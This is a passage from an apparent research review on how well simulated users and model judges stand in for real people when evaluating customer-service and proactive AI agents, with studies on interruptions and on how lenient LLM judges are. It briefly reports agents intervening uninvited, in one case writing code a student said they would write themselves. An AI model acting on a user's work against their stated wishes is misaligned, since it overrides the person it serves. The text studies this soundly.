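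Part of that error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. Where all five simulated runs had failed, the agent's success rate with people could only equal or exceed the simulated rate of zero. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), so some of the "hardest" tasks may have been easier than they looked. That would make the simulation seem to underestimate the agent. The result at the 60% level, where the agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans, is harder to explain this way. GPT-4o averaged 67.8% over all 115 tasks, so repeating the simulated runs would be more likely to raise the 60% figure than to lower it by 21 points. Still, each level contains only three tasks.

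The results also varied by demographic group. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates for these two groups were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the AAVE group had only 22 people. The agent's success rates with young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ significantly from its rate with young Americans. A benchmark with one simulated customer gives a single success rate, which can't be accurate for all these groups.

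The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users to decide who was at fault. They blamed the user alone in 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users, and the agent alone in 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. People misunderstood tasks or carried out only part of them, so agents faced more user confusion with people. A simulated customer that follows its instructions more exactly gives the agent less practice in noticing such confusion before it acts.

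### Pushing back at the wrong moment

Both customer-service studies suggest that simulated users are too easy to deal with. Huang, by contrast, found a simulator that objected too often. Huang used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and selected replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Each simulator read the conversation through that reply and wrote the user's next message. A language model then classified each real or simulated message as pushback if it doubted or rejected the assistant's reply or insisted on the user's position.

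In the main sample of 1,777 conversations, real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, pushed back after 27.1% of both. Huang measures the difference with a stance gap:

$$\Delta = P(\text{pushback} \mid \text{challenge}) - P(\text{pushback} \mid \text{endorsement})$$

$$D = \Delta_{\text{sim}} - \Delta_{\text{real}}$$

For people, $\Delta$ is 20.5 − 8.2 = 12.3 percentage points. For GPT-6 Luna, $\Delta$ is zero, so $D$ is −12.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −17 to −8. A constant error in the pushback rates cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, so the stance gap tests effect agreement, not level agreement.

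GPT-6 Luna's pushback depended much more on whether the assistant was right than on whether it agreed with the user. Huang had a language model judge the correctness of the assistant's position and split the results, in percent:

| Assistant's reply | Real users who pushed back | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2 | 16.2 |
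| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2 | 58.1 |

In one conversation, a user argued that an outside observer never sees anything fall into a black hole, so the hole must evaporate before anything falls in. The assistant agreed that the observer never sees the crossing. The real user then repeated the argument, but GPT-6 Luna, playing that user, stopped defending it and explained why it was wrong.

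The size of the stance gap depends on what counts as pushback. GPT-6 Luna responded to 21.2% of challenges by writing that the assistant had misread its request ("I meant ..."), compared with 5.7% for people. A second language model read 40 of these messages and classed about half as rephrased insistence. Counting a similar share as pushback shrinks $D$ to between −8 and −5 points, and counting them all raises it to +3. The split by correctness remains even when all of them are counted. But the correctness labels came from a model in the same family as GPT-6 Luna, so "incorrect" partly means incorrect by that family's standards. With labels from a Claude model on 150 challenges, GPT-6 Luna still pushed back about twice as often when the assistant was wrong, but so did people (27% against 14% for people).

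Other simulators came closer to people in how much the assistant's stance affected them:

| Simulator | Pushback after challenge, people / simulator | Pushback after endorsement, people / simulator | Stance gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.5 / 27.1 | 8.2 / 27.1 | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.7 / 33.8 | 7.9 / 25.6 | −4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.2 / 13.5 | 9.4 / 7.1 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.4 / 50.0 | 9.4 / 33.0 | +5 |
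| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.2 / 43.4 | 9.4 / 23.6 | +8 |

Sonnet and Opus reacted to disagreement as well as to errors, so their stance gaps were closer to zero. Huang doesn't establish why they differ from GPT-6 Luna. Both pushed back far more often than people did, so they matched changes in people's pushback better but its overall rate worse. Haiku was the only simulator that pushed back less often than people. The three Claude simulators covered only 200 conversations, so the exact size of their gaps is uncertain.

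These results show that compliance bias does not describe simulated users in general, since a simulator can be too easy on an agent that is selling something and too hard on one that gets a fact wrong.

### Customers under pressure and shoppers with model doubles

In Chen's study of a matchmaking service, 45.3% of real customers' messages after a sales pitch from the agent showed them considering the purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated customers' messages. After a neutral question, the figures were almost equal, at 3.5% and 4.7%. An agent that learned from these simulated customers would overestimate how effective pitching is.

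Chen concludes that the simulator also suppresses resistance specifically after pressure, but the evidence for this is weaker. Resistance was 8.2 points lower among simulated customers than real ones both when the agent pushed to close the sale (10.7% vs. 18.9%) and after a neutral question (2.4% vs. 10.6%). Only the first difference is statistically significant, but it comes from twice as many messages. The simulated customers may have resisted less whatever the agent did.

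Chen's experiment compared real customers' messages with messages a simulator wrote at the same points in the conversation. The simulated customers sounded less like people about to leave. Although the paper's title refers to customers who walk away, the experiment didn't measure departures, so it doesn't show how long simulated customers would stay.

Chen also found that when the simulator was allowed to be uninterested, its error moved from non-buyers to buyers, and interprets this as the simulator failing to learn who should lose interest. Some of that error would remain even with a perfect simulator. Suppose that after the same conversation, half of all customers reply warmly and later buy, while the other half say they are busy and don't buy. A simulator given only the conversation and a demographic profile has no information about which half it is playing. If it replies warmly half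 the time, it matches the population exactly, but it seems too eager compared with the non-buyers and too cold compared with the buyers. The simulator that was allowed to be uninterested showed roughly this pattern. Without that permission, the simulator was too eager on average across both groups, which the missing information doesn't explain.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, tried to give each simulator more knowledge of the person it was playing. They observed 40 people shopping with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to build a double of each. They gave each double a description that combined the person's survey answers with shopping habits they had inferred from the recorded sessions. Each shopper and each double then had the same two tasks, such as finding a monitor for under $400.

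People and their doubles sent similar numbers of messages per session (1.9 and 2.1 on average), but the doubles clicked on more of the recommended products (1.9 against 1.2) and chose the same product as their human counterpart in only 1.3% of cases. Sun and colleagues also report close agreement on whether to buy. This is weak evidence that the doubles behave like people, because the task instructions told shoppers to put a suitable product in the cart and every human participant bought something.

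The clearest difference relevant to mistakes was in the comments that people and their doubles made after shopping. One person was frustrated because Rufus had mistaken their gender and offered the wrong clothes, and others complained that it showed fewer options than an ordinary search. The doubles rarely mentioned anything negative and mostly praised Rufus as efficient and well organised. But they rated their chosen products lower than people did (3.97 out of 5 against 4.5), so they were not more positive about everything. Each double had its own conversation with Rufus and may not have met the mistake that annoyed its counterpart, so the doubles may have complained less because their sessions went better, because they were more forgiving, or both.

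### What might explain the differences

Chen attributes the simulators' excess interest to instruction tuning, which trains a language model to be a helpful assistant. This training rewards replies that move a conversation forward and contains few examples of people who stall or fall silent. The explanation fits the simulated customer that apologised when the agent found the wrong reservation. It fits GPT-6 Luna's behaviour only if being helpful includes correcting false claims, even those of the person it is playing. Because the explanation covers both too little pushback and too much, it can't be used to predict which a new simulator will show.

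Simulated users also have the whole task description and can supply any detail at once, but this can't be the whole explanation for how they differ from people. The people in both customer-service studies had the same instructions on their screens and still wrote shorter messages and caused more failures. People may skim the text or forget part of it, whereas a model can repeat every detail.

Knowledge about the world may matter more when the assistant disagrees. Huang compares GPT-6 Luna's behaviour to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of ignoring what one knows when taking the view of someone who doesn't know it. But the study didn't measure what the users or the simulators knew. Telling GPT-6 Luna to limit its knowledge barely reduced its objections to challenges that the judging model considered wrong, which suggests that knowledge isn't the only cause.

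Neither simulated customers nor the paid participants in the customer-service studies had anything to lose if the agent booked the wrong flight, so the lack of a stake can't explain why the two groups behaved differently. Real customers have more reason to object because the money is their own, so those studies may understate how much simulators differ from them. Only Chen's study included customers who were deciding about their own money, and nobody has put paid participants and real customers through the same conversations.

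### Attempts to repair the simulators

Zhou and colleagues used their own findings to write a better prompt for GPT-5-mini. They told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, some features moved towards people's behaviour and others away from it:

| Measure, in percent | People | Default prompt | New prompt |
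|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a polite phrase | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Words that came in the first two turns | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Turns that expressed uncertainty | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Turns with emotional words | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Turns that changed strategy | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

After Zhou and colleagues told the simulator to show frustration, the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Nearly all of the loss came from a drop in the error-reaction score from 73.6 to 50.1 and a rise in calibration error from 0.18 to 0.29. The simulator also used fewer emotional words, but even people rarely use them, so a few messages can change the score on that measure considerably. A drop from 1.3% to 0.7% of turns lowers agreement from 100 to 70. Zhou and colleagues present this as a small first test and don't conclude that prompts can never help.

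*Lost in Simulation* also tested a smaller change, telling the simulated customer to use polite phrases at most once or twice in a conversation. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. With this change, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty, which the paper takes as a sign of how sensitive simulation is to prompts. With only five runs per task, though, some would probably have moved even if the prompt had stayed the same. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city from the participants' country reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenyans by 8.6.

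Huang gave GPT-6 Luna, before each reply, three messages that real users had written after similar challenges or endorsements. Its pushback rate fell to about 24%, closer to people's, but it still pushed back equally often after challenges and endorsements. Three random messages from real users worked about as well.

Limiting the simulator's knowledge did more. Huang told GPT-6 Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew and to respond to whether the assistant agreed with them. In 360 conversations, the difference between its pushback after challenges and after endorsements rose to 12 points, close to the 10 points for people. Most of the improvement came from endorsements of false claims, where pushback fell from 56.6% to 41.3%. After challenges that the judging model considered incorrect, pushback fell only from 53.7% to 52.0%. The simulator less often attacked the position it was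 supposed to hold, though still far more often than real users did, and it kept checking the assistant's facts. The share of cases with no reply also rose from 3.5% to 13.1%. Because the prompt named the behaviour Huang was measuring, the simulator may only have been following that instruction.

### From mistakes to unprompted actions

The variation between simulators is the finding most likely to hold for unprompted actions. Changing a simulator's model or prompt changed how often simulated users objected and what they objected to, and there is no apparent reason these differences would disappear when the agent acts unprompted. A test that uses objections to count unwanted actions could therefore give a higher count with one simulated user than with another, even if the agent behaved identically.

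GPT-6 Luna's sensitivity to correctness may make it a poor judge of whether a user would welcome an agent's action. An agent can competently do something the user never wanted, such as sorting a folder whose owner liked it as it was. A simulated user that objects mainly to errors might accept this, but complain about a small mistake in work that a person was glad to have done for them. Huang studied claims in conversation, so this prediction still needs to be tested with actions.

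The rates themselves don't carry over to proactive agents. A customer who has asked for a change to a booking is watching the conversation and can compare the result with the request. Someone whose agent acts unprompted may be doing something else at the time, so they have to notice the action, work out whether they had allowed it, and decide whether it is worth the trouble to undo. None of these studies measured these steps, so the 14-point difference in success between people and the most favourable simulator can't be used to correct the results of tests of proactive agents.

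These experiments also make it hard to study users leaving a conversation, because most required a reply or a finished task. In a random sample of 300 conversations, Huang included users who never wrote back and counted their silence as no pushback. Real users left slightly more often after a challenge, but GPT-6 Luna declined to reply more often after an endorsement. Leaving is uncertain evidence of dissatisfaction, though, because people also stop writing when they have what they need.

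## How people respond to interruptions, and what simulations leave out

People often receive an unprompted offer while busy with something else. They have to stop, read the offer, decide about it and then find their place again in what they were doing. Most of this happens outside the conversation, so a person who politely declines can lose a minute of work and the transcript will look the same as if they had lost nothing.

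### What an interruption costs

Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, divide an interruption by a computer alert into phases. After the alert, a person may save a file or finish a sentence before switching away from the task. They then deal with the alert, and may open other programs too. When they return to the task, they have to work out where they left off. Iqbal and Horvitz logged 27 of their colleagues at Microsoft for two weeks and counted an average of 4.3 email alerts and 3.2 instant-message alerts an hour. Employees who responded to an alert immediately took about two seconds to switch programs, which leaves little time to save a file or finish a sentence first.

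Even a very short interruption can make someone lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had people complete a series of computer steps in a fixed order. The participants were 300 undergraduates, according to HealthDay's *Even Brief Interruptions Dramatically Increase Errors*. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step took, doubled the rate of mistakes in the order of the steps, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other kinds of mistake did not become more common, which suggests that people lost their place without losing general concentration.

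Reading a one-line proposal takes about as long as these interruptions did. But someone writing an email can see on the screen how far they have got, so they may lose their place less easily than the students did.

Other costs don't appear in the work at all. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a personnel manager who has returned from holiday to a full inbox. Each participant answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with a question that they had to answer at once. The questions in one set concerned personnel matters, and those in the other concerned unrelated topics, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees. These are the averages, with the ratings on a 20-point scale:

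| Measure | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors in the emails | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People worked about 10% faster when interrupted, not counting the time spent on the questions, partly because they wrote shorter emails. They made no more errors. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose, and that this takes more effort and causes more stress. The finished emails don't show that effort or stress, and a simulated test that scores an agent on the final state of the user's apps would miss them too.

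By contrast, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper that Robert Marsh co-wrote, reports longer task times but no effect on stress, pressure or flow. Interruptions therefore seem to disrupt people in different ways in different settings, and none of these experiments provides a figure that a simulation could simply adopt. Mark and colleagues' participants also had to answer every question, whereas people can ignore an agent's offer, so an offer is presumably less disruptive.

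It is harder to establish whether annoyance builds up. Mark and colleagues found the higher ratings after only about 20 minutes of interrupted work, and could not say whether people would get used to the interruptions or feel worse over time. Either could happen with an assistant that makes offers all day.

### When an offer is worth the interruption

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats offering unrequested help as a decision under uncertainty about what the user wants. Its example is LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut read it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something because of it. LookOut then decided whether to open the calendar.

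Let $p$ be the probability that the user has the goal $G$, and let $u$ be the value to the user of each outcome. Acting ($A$) and not acting ($\neg A$) then have these expected values:

$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

The agent should act when the first is larger. In a simplified version, wanted help is worth 1, unwanted help costs $c$, and silence is worth 0. Acting then pays when $p - (1-p)c > 0$, which gives the threshold

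$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If unwanted help does as much harm as wanted help does good, $c$ is 1 and the agent should act only when the chance that the user wants help is above 50%. If a simulation counts only a quarter of this harm, $c$ is 0.25 and the threshold falls to $0.25/1.25$, or 20%. An agent tuned in that simulation will step in when the chance is 30%, because each such offer seems to gain $0.3 - 0.7 \times 0.25 = 0.125$ on average, while the real user loses 0.4 on average. If the simulation counts none of the harm, the agent will step in whenever there is any chance that the user wants help.

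A benchmark's scoring can imply a value for interruptions even if its designers never chose one. Lu and colleagues' rule, for example, gives equal credit for an accepted proposal and a correct silence. If $p$ is the probability that the user would accept a proposal, the expected score is $p$ for making one and $1-p$ for staying silent. To maximize its score, the agent should therefore make a proposal whenever $p$ is above 50%, whether the user is idle or deep in thought.

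Horvitz expected the values to change with the situation. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because unwanted help does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because the user loses more if the agent fails to help. In the simplified version with $c = 1$, counting such a failure as a loss of 1 lowers the threshold from 50% to 33%.

The agent can also ask before it acts. Asking is usually less harmful than acting when the user doesn't want help, and less useful when they do, because they have to answer. In an invented example, a wanted action scores 1 and an unwanted one −1, while a wanted question scores 0.8 and an unwanted one −0.2. The agent should then stay silent when the chance that the user wants help is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 80%, and act without asking when it is above 80%. A simulation therefore needs a separate penalty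 for unwanted questions. Without one, the agent should ask rather than stay silent whenever there is any chance that the user wants help.

LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the thresholds directly. A simulation also needs a source for its values, because Horvitz's rule doesn't supply them.

### Proactive assistants in programmers' work

Much of the direct evidence on how people respond to offers of help from language models comes from programming, where the assistant can see the user's work in the code editor. In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive ones. The standard proactive assistant offered suggestions after a student paused for five seconds, at most once every 20 seconds, and also as soon as a program produced an error.

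Students passed more test cases with all three proactive assistants than with ordinary chat, by 11.6% to 18%, but their opinions of the assistants varied much more. Of those who had the standard assistant, 90% preferred it to ordinary chat, as did 80% of those whose version added a button to preview changes in the code. Only 47% of those with the "persistent" version preferred it. That version waited just five seconds between suggestions and showed five at a time instead of three, and several users called it distracting or annoying. It still improved results by 11.6%, about as much as the version with previews. As in Mark and colleagues' experiment, people's output held up when their experience got worse.

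The size of that drop is hard to interpret because the persistent version also lacked some of the instructions that guided the other assistants' suggestions, so its suggestions may have been worse as well as more frequent. The 90% figure is probably too favorable. The ordinary chat assistant could not see the student's code, and some students said they liked it less for that reason, so they were partly choosing an assistant that could see what they were working on.

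Students could also click to accept or reject a suggestion, but they did so only 75 times. The resulting acceptance rate of 92% (69 acceptances and 6 rejections) means very little, because students could ignore a suggestion they didn't want without rejecting it. Clicking "accept" also only added the suggestion to the chat, and students mostly used suggestions by expanding, previewing or copying them.

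*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) reports the outcome of every intervention by a proactive programming agent, including those that people ignored. Eighteen computer science students each completed three programming tasks, one with an assistant that only answered requests and two with versions of the proactive agent. The agent could send a message or edit the code directly, so some interventions were unprompted actions rather than proposals. Of its 398 interventions, students engaged with 212 (53.3%), for example by replying or using the agent's code, and ignored or failed to notice 138 (34.7%). The other 48 (12.1%) were disruptions, which the paper defines as cases where a student turned to the agent's action, found it unhelpful and interruptive, and dismissed or reversed it.

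The students' responses depended on what triggered the agent. They engaged with 73.1% of interventions after pasting several lines of code and 66.7% after running the program. After finishing a block of code, they ignored about half of the interventions, and many of the ignored ones only acknowledged the code and asked whether they needed more help. The agent also intervened after 30 seconds without activity, on the assumption that an idle user has attention to spare. Students said they were usually thinking at those moments and would rather ask for help themselves once they had failed to solve the problem.

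On a seven-point scale of disruption, students rated the assistant that waited for requests 1.6 on average and the basic proactive agent 4.6. A version with a visible cursor and separate conversations attached to lines of code averaged 3.8, but the difference from the basic agent was not statistically significant.

Unprompted help can also save attention. Students took about 19 or 20 seconds on average to make sense of a response from the two proactive agents, compared with 34.5 seconds for one from the assistant that waited for requests. A full estimate of an intervention's value has to include both this saving and the disruption.

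### Five days in a commercial code editor

Students working on set tasks for an hour or so have no deadlines or colleagues to think about. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use by studying 15 professional developers who did their own work for five days in Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains. The researchers had added a feature called ProAIDE, which showed a small notice offering to improve the quality of the code. The developer could open the suggestions, dismiss the notice or ignore it.

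ProAIDE made 229 offers at three kinds of moment. Developers engaged with 52% of the 155 offers made after a commit, which saves a finished set of changes to the project's history. They engaged with 46% of the 35 offers made after they gave the editor's AI an unclear instruction. They engaged with only 31% of the 39 offers made after they declined an edit the AI suggested, and dismissed 62%. One developer compared this last kind of offer to advertising.

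Kuo and colleagues conclude that offers work best at natural breaks, which agrees with Pu and colleagues' results for offers made after developers pasted code or ran a program. The 21-point difference between commits and declined edits is about 2.5 times its standard error, but that calculation treats all offers as independent, even though the same few developers received them repeatedly. The offers also differed in content. After a commit, ProAIDE offered a review, while after a declined edit it offered more help to a developer who had just turned down its suggestion. Some of the dismissals may therefore reflect the developer's opinion of the assistant rather than the timing of the offer.

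Engagement in this study means only that a developer opened the suggestions, which the published rates imply happened about 109 times. Kuo and colleagues had 33 proactive chats in which they could time how long developers took to accept or copy suggested code, so developers probably used far fewer suggestions than they opened, although some reviews may have contained no code to take. Developers took an average of 45 seconds in these chats, compared with 101 seconds in chats they had started themselves. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that a likely reason for the difference is that the proactive chats more often contained changes ready to apply.

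JetBrains employed the two lead authors, funded the work, made the editor and supplied the participants from its research panel. All participants already used AI tools at least weekly. Developers who had never chosen such tools might well dismiss more offers, though none of this makes the results wrong. The studies are not fully independent of each other, since Valerie Chen, who led *Need Help?*, also co-wrote this one.

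### Offers that people ignore

In Pu and colleagues' data, the agent's success rate is $212/398$, or 53%, if ignored offers count as failures, and $212/(212+48)$, or about 82%, if they are left out. A developer could accurately report either number as the agent's acceptance rate for the same 398 events.

This is only an illustration, because someone can refuse an offer without finding it disruptive. Students counted as "engaged" also did not necessarily accept the agent's help, since some may have replied to tell it to stop. One student recalled that the agent wrote an import statement after they had told it they would write it themselves.

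Kuo and colleagues recorded dismissals directly, so the same calculation is cleaner there. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of offers:

| Moment of the offer | Engaged | Dismissed | Ignored | Rate if ignored offers count as failures | Rate if they are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an unclear instruction | 16 | 8 | 11 | 46% | 67% |
| After a declined edit | 12 | 24 | 3 | 31% | 33% |

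Leaving out the ignored offers raises the rate at one moment by 21 points and at the other by 2 or 3, which widens the difference between them from 15 points to 33. How ignored offers are counted therefore affects comparisons as well as the rates themselves, and two agents could swap ranks if people tended to ignore one and dismiss the other.

Neither rule is right in general, because people don't respond to offers for different reasons. They may not have seen the offer, in which case it didn't interrupt them and they never made a decision. They may have spent a few seconds reading it and silently rejected it. They may have meant to return to it later. Or they may have used it without interacting with it. Chen and colleagues point out that a suggestion nobody accepts can still help indirectly. A log that contains only "no response" doesn't separate these cases, and Pu and colleagues put ignored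 and unnoticed interventions in one category.

An active dismissal is ambiguous too. Before the five-day study, Kuo and colleagues watched seven JetBrains developers use an early version of ProAIDE. They found that developers often rejected suggestions because they had switched tasks, not because they disapproved of the suggestion. A developer might have welcomed the same suggestion an hour later, so an agent should not learn from these rejections to stop making such suggestions.

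LookOut's handling of silence took some of this uncertainty into account. After asking its question, it waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help. If the user stayed silent, it withdrew with an apologetic gesture. Horvitz compared the intended manner to that of a courteous butler who notices when someone is too busy even to respond.

Reporting the shares of offers that people accepted, declined and left unanswered would be more informative. Readers could then apply either rule and see whether people welcomed an improved agent's offers more or just noticed them more often.

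### What a turn-based simulation leaves out

In PARE, a simulated phone from Nathani and colleagues, the user model has no work to lose while it considers a proposal or looks for more information. Its prompt keeps its goal and the record of its actions word for word, so it can return to them after any number of proposals. Altmann and colleagues' students had to rely on memory alone, and interruptions of less than three seconds were enough to disturb it. The most obvious drawback for the user model is that dealing with a proposal uses up some of its ten turns.

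Some simulations give the user an activity, but the simulated participants in Xuan and colleagues' GIDEA platform still agreed to talk far too often while asleep or washing. Naming an activity in a prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will account for how an interruption could disrupt it.

Time pressure is missing for a related reason. A one-line proposal and a one-page proposal can each take up a single turn, but reading the second might take a minute that a person doesn't have. Researchers can tell a simulated user that it is in a hurry, but it is not obvious how being in a hurry affects a person's response. By Horvitz's reasoning, a hurried user has more to gain from good help, while Mark and colleagues found that interruptions make people feel more rushed. A simulated user that simply refused more often when told to hurry would capture only part of this.

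People also miss offers altogether, whereas the user model in PARE always sees the proposal. In Pu and colleagues' study, students responded to 65% of interventions, and 82% of those responses were engagement, which gives the overall engagement rate of 53%. A simulated user that always responds could match the 82% and still overstate engagement, because its overall rate would be 82% instead of 53%. A simulator could hide some proposals from the user model at random, but people probably overlook more when they are concentrating. If so, an agent with poor timing would have more of its offers overlooked than one with good timing, and random hiding would not reproduce that difference.

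Simulations have done more to address fatigue over days than any of their other omissions. Oh and colleagues' Proactivity-Gym covers several simulated days, and the judge in Kim and colleagues' ProPerSim gives lower scores to recommendations that come too often. In ProPerSim, though, a language model estimates how annoyed a resident would be, while no activity is actually interrupted and no resident switches the assistant off.

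There is little human evidence to check such estimates against. Kuo and colleagues report that engagement rates stayed stable over the five days, and take this as a sign that repeated exposure didn't make offers after commits less useful. But the number of computers on which developers were actively using the feature fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth. If the most annoyed developers stopped first, the average rate could stay level even as individuals grew tired of the offers. The fall may have other causes, since 15 participants completed surveys for five days. The computer records were anonymous, so nobody can match them to the developers' opinions. A longer study would have to follow the same people and count those who turn the feature off, as well as measure the responses of those who keep it on.

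LookOut included an early attempt to model attention from users' behaviour. Horvitz and his colleagues recorded how long several users looked at an email before opening the scheduling service themselves. This time rose with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve. LookOut used the curve to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading, and it could fit a new curve to an individual by watching them work. The model covered only one kind of task, and it estimated when someone would be ready for help, not how much harm an early offer would do. A simulated user could use a similar curve to decide when an offer had come too soon.

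## Whether model judges can tell wanted help from unwanted help

ProactiveBench has no user in its test, so all its scores depend on a judge's verdicts about whether a person would have wanted the agent to step in. Its designers compared several judges with people before choosing one.

### How ProactiveBench collected its labels

Lu and colleagues had nine language models read descriptions of a user's activity and predict a task the user might want done, or predict nothing, which meant staying silent. For each event, they kept the five predictions closest to each other in meaning. This probably removed the most unusual offers of help, both good and bad.

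Three annotators then voted to accept or reject each prediction, or to "reject all" if the events did not suggest any task the user might hand over, and the majority decided. If they accepted at least one prediction for an event, the user counted as needing help at that moment, and staying silent counted as a mistake. "Need" therefore depended partly on what the nine models predicted. If all five predictions missed what the user wanted, the labels would not show that the user had wanted help.

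The result was 1,760 entries, each with one prediction and verdicts from three annotators. In one entry, a user takes notes on sustainable branding, looks at a company's eco-friendly loungewear and writes down the prices. The agent stays silent, and all three annotators reject that choice.

The entries fall into four cases:

- In a missed need, the user needs help and the agent stays silent.
- In a rightful silence, the user needs no help and the agent offers none.
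- In a wanted offer, the user needs help and accepts what the agent proposes.
- In an unwanted offer, the user needs no help but the agent proposes something anyway.

A judge that agrees with the annotators approves rightful silences and wanted offers, and rejects missed needs and unwanted offers.

### Five judges on 120 items

Lu and colleagues kept 120 entries for testing and published how often each of five judges agreed with the annotators' majority in each case. Every percentage is a whole number of thirtieths. Assuming 30 items per case reproduces the published accuracy, precision and recall of all five judges, so the number of items each judge approved must have been as follows:

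| Judge | Wanted offers (30) | Unwanted offers (30) | Rightful silences (30) | Missed needs (30) | All items (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' majority | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 30 | 30 | 29 | 119 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 30 | 28 | 25 | 20 | 103 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26 | 20 | 17 | 13 | 76 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29 | 26 | 9 | 6 | 70 |
| Reward model | 30 | 0 | 26 | 6 | 62 |

GPT-4o agreed with people on every wanted offer and on no unwanted one. It approved 119 of the 120 items and matched the annotators on 61, about as many as a coin toss would. Yet its F1 score, a common summary of a classifier's performance, was a respectable-looking 67.0%. With approval as the positive verdict,

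$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of items that both the judge and the annotators approved, $FP$ the number that only the judge approved, and $FN$ the number that only the annotators approved. For GPT-4o this gives $120/(120+59+0)$, or 67.0%. A judge that approved everything would get $120/(120+60+0)$, or 66.7%.

F1 does not count correct rejections, although this judge should reject half the items. GPT-4o scores higher on F1 than GPT-4o-mini (63.2%), but GPT-4o-mini agreed with the annotators more often, on 70 items. Kappa is a better measure because it corrects for chance agreement. The annotators approved exactly half the items, so any judge would agree with them half the time by chance, and kappa equals twice the accuracy minus one. It is 0.02 for GPT-4o, 0.10 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 0.12 for LLaMA-3.1-70B and 0.17 for GPT-4o-mini, so none of the four could usefully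 tell wanted help from unwanted help.

The prompt that Lu and colleagues published for the reward model tells it to answer as the user and to "minimize interruptions from the assistant by only accepting tasks that are valuable". GPT-4o probably had the same instruction, yet it approved all 30 unwanted offers.

Lu and colleagues explain that the untrained judges could not infer what the user might need and tended to accept any help, however vague. That fits the judges' approval of unwanted offers, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o also approved 29 cases in which the agent stayed silent and people thought it should have helped.

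### Approving everything and preferring action

GPT-4o approved the agent's behavior whether it offered help or stayed silent. LLaMA-3.1-8B favored offers, approving 55 of the 60 offers but only 15 of the 60 silences, whereas the annotators approved 30 of each. It rejected most of the appropriate silences and approved most of the unwanted offers, so its verdict depended more on whether the agent had acted than on whether the user needed help.

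Two differences separate the biases. If a judge approves $O$ of the 60 offers and $S$ of the 60 silences, then

$$\text{leniency} = \frac{O+S}{120} - \frac{60}{120}, \qquad \text{preference for action} = \frac{O}{60} - \frac{S}{60}$$

Leniency and preference for action are both zero for the annotators. GPT-4o has a leniency of 49 percentage points and a preference for action of only 2, while LLaMA-3.1-8B has a leniency of 8 and a preference for action of 67. The other two untrained judges show some of each, with a leniency of 36 and a preference for action of 22 for LLaMA-3.1-70B, and 13 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini.

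These biases affect the comparison of agents differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a user needs help at 40 of 100 moments. An eager agent makes an offer at every moment, and its offers are good whenever the user needs one. A selective agent makes good offers at 30 of the 40 moments and stays silent at the other 70. If each judge approved items at the rates it showed in the test, it would approve this many of each agent's decisions:

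| Judge | Eager agent | Selective agent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 91 | 49 |
| Reward model | 40 | 84 |

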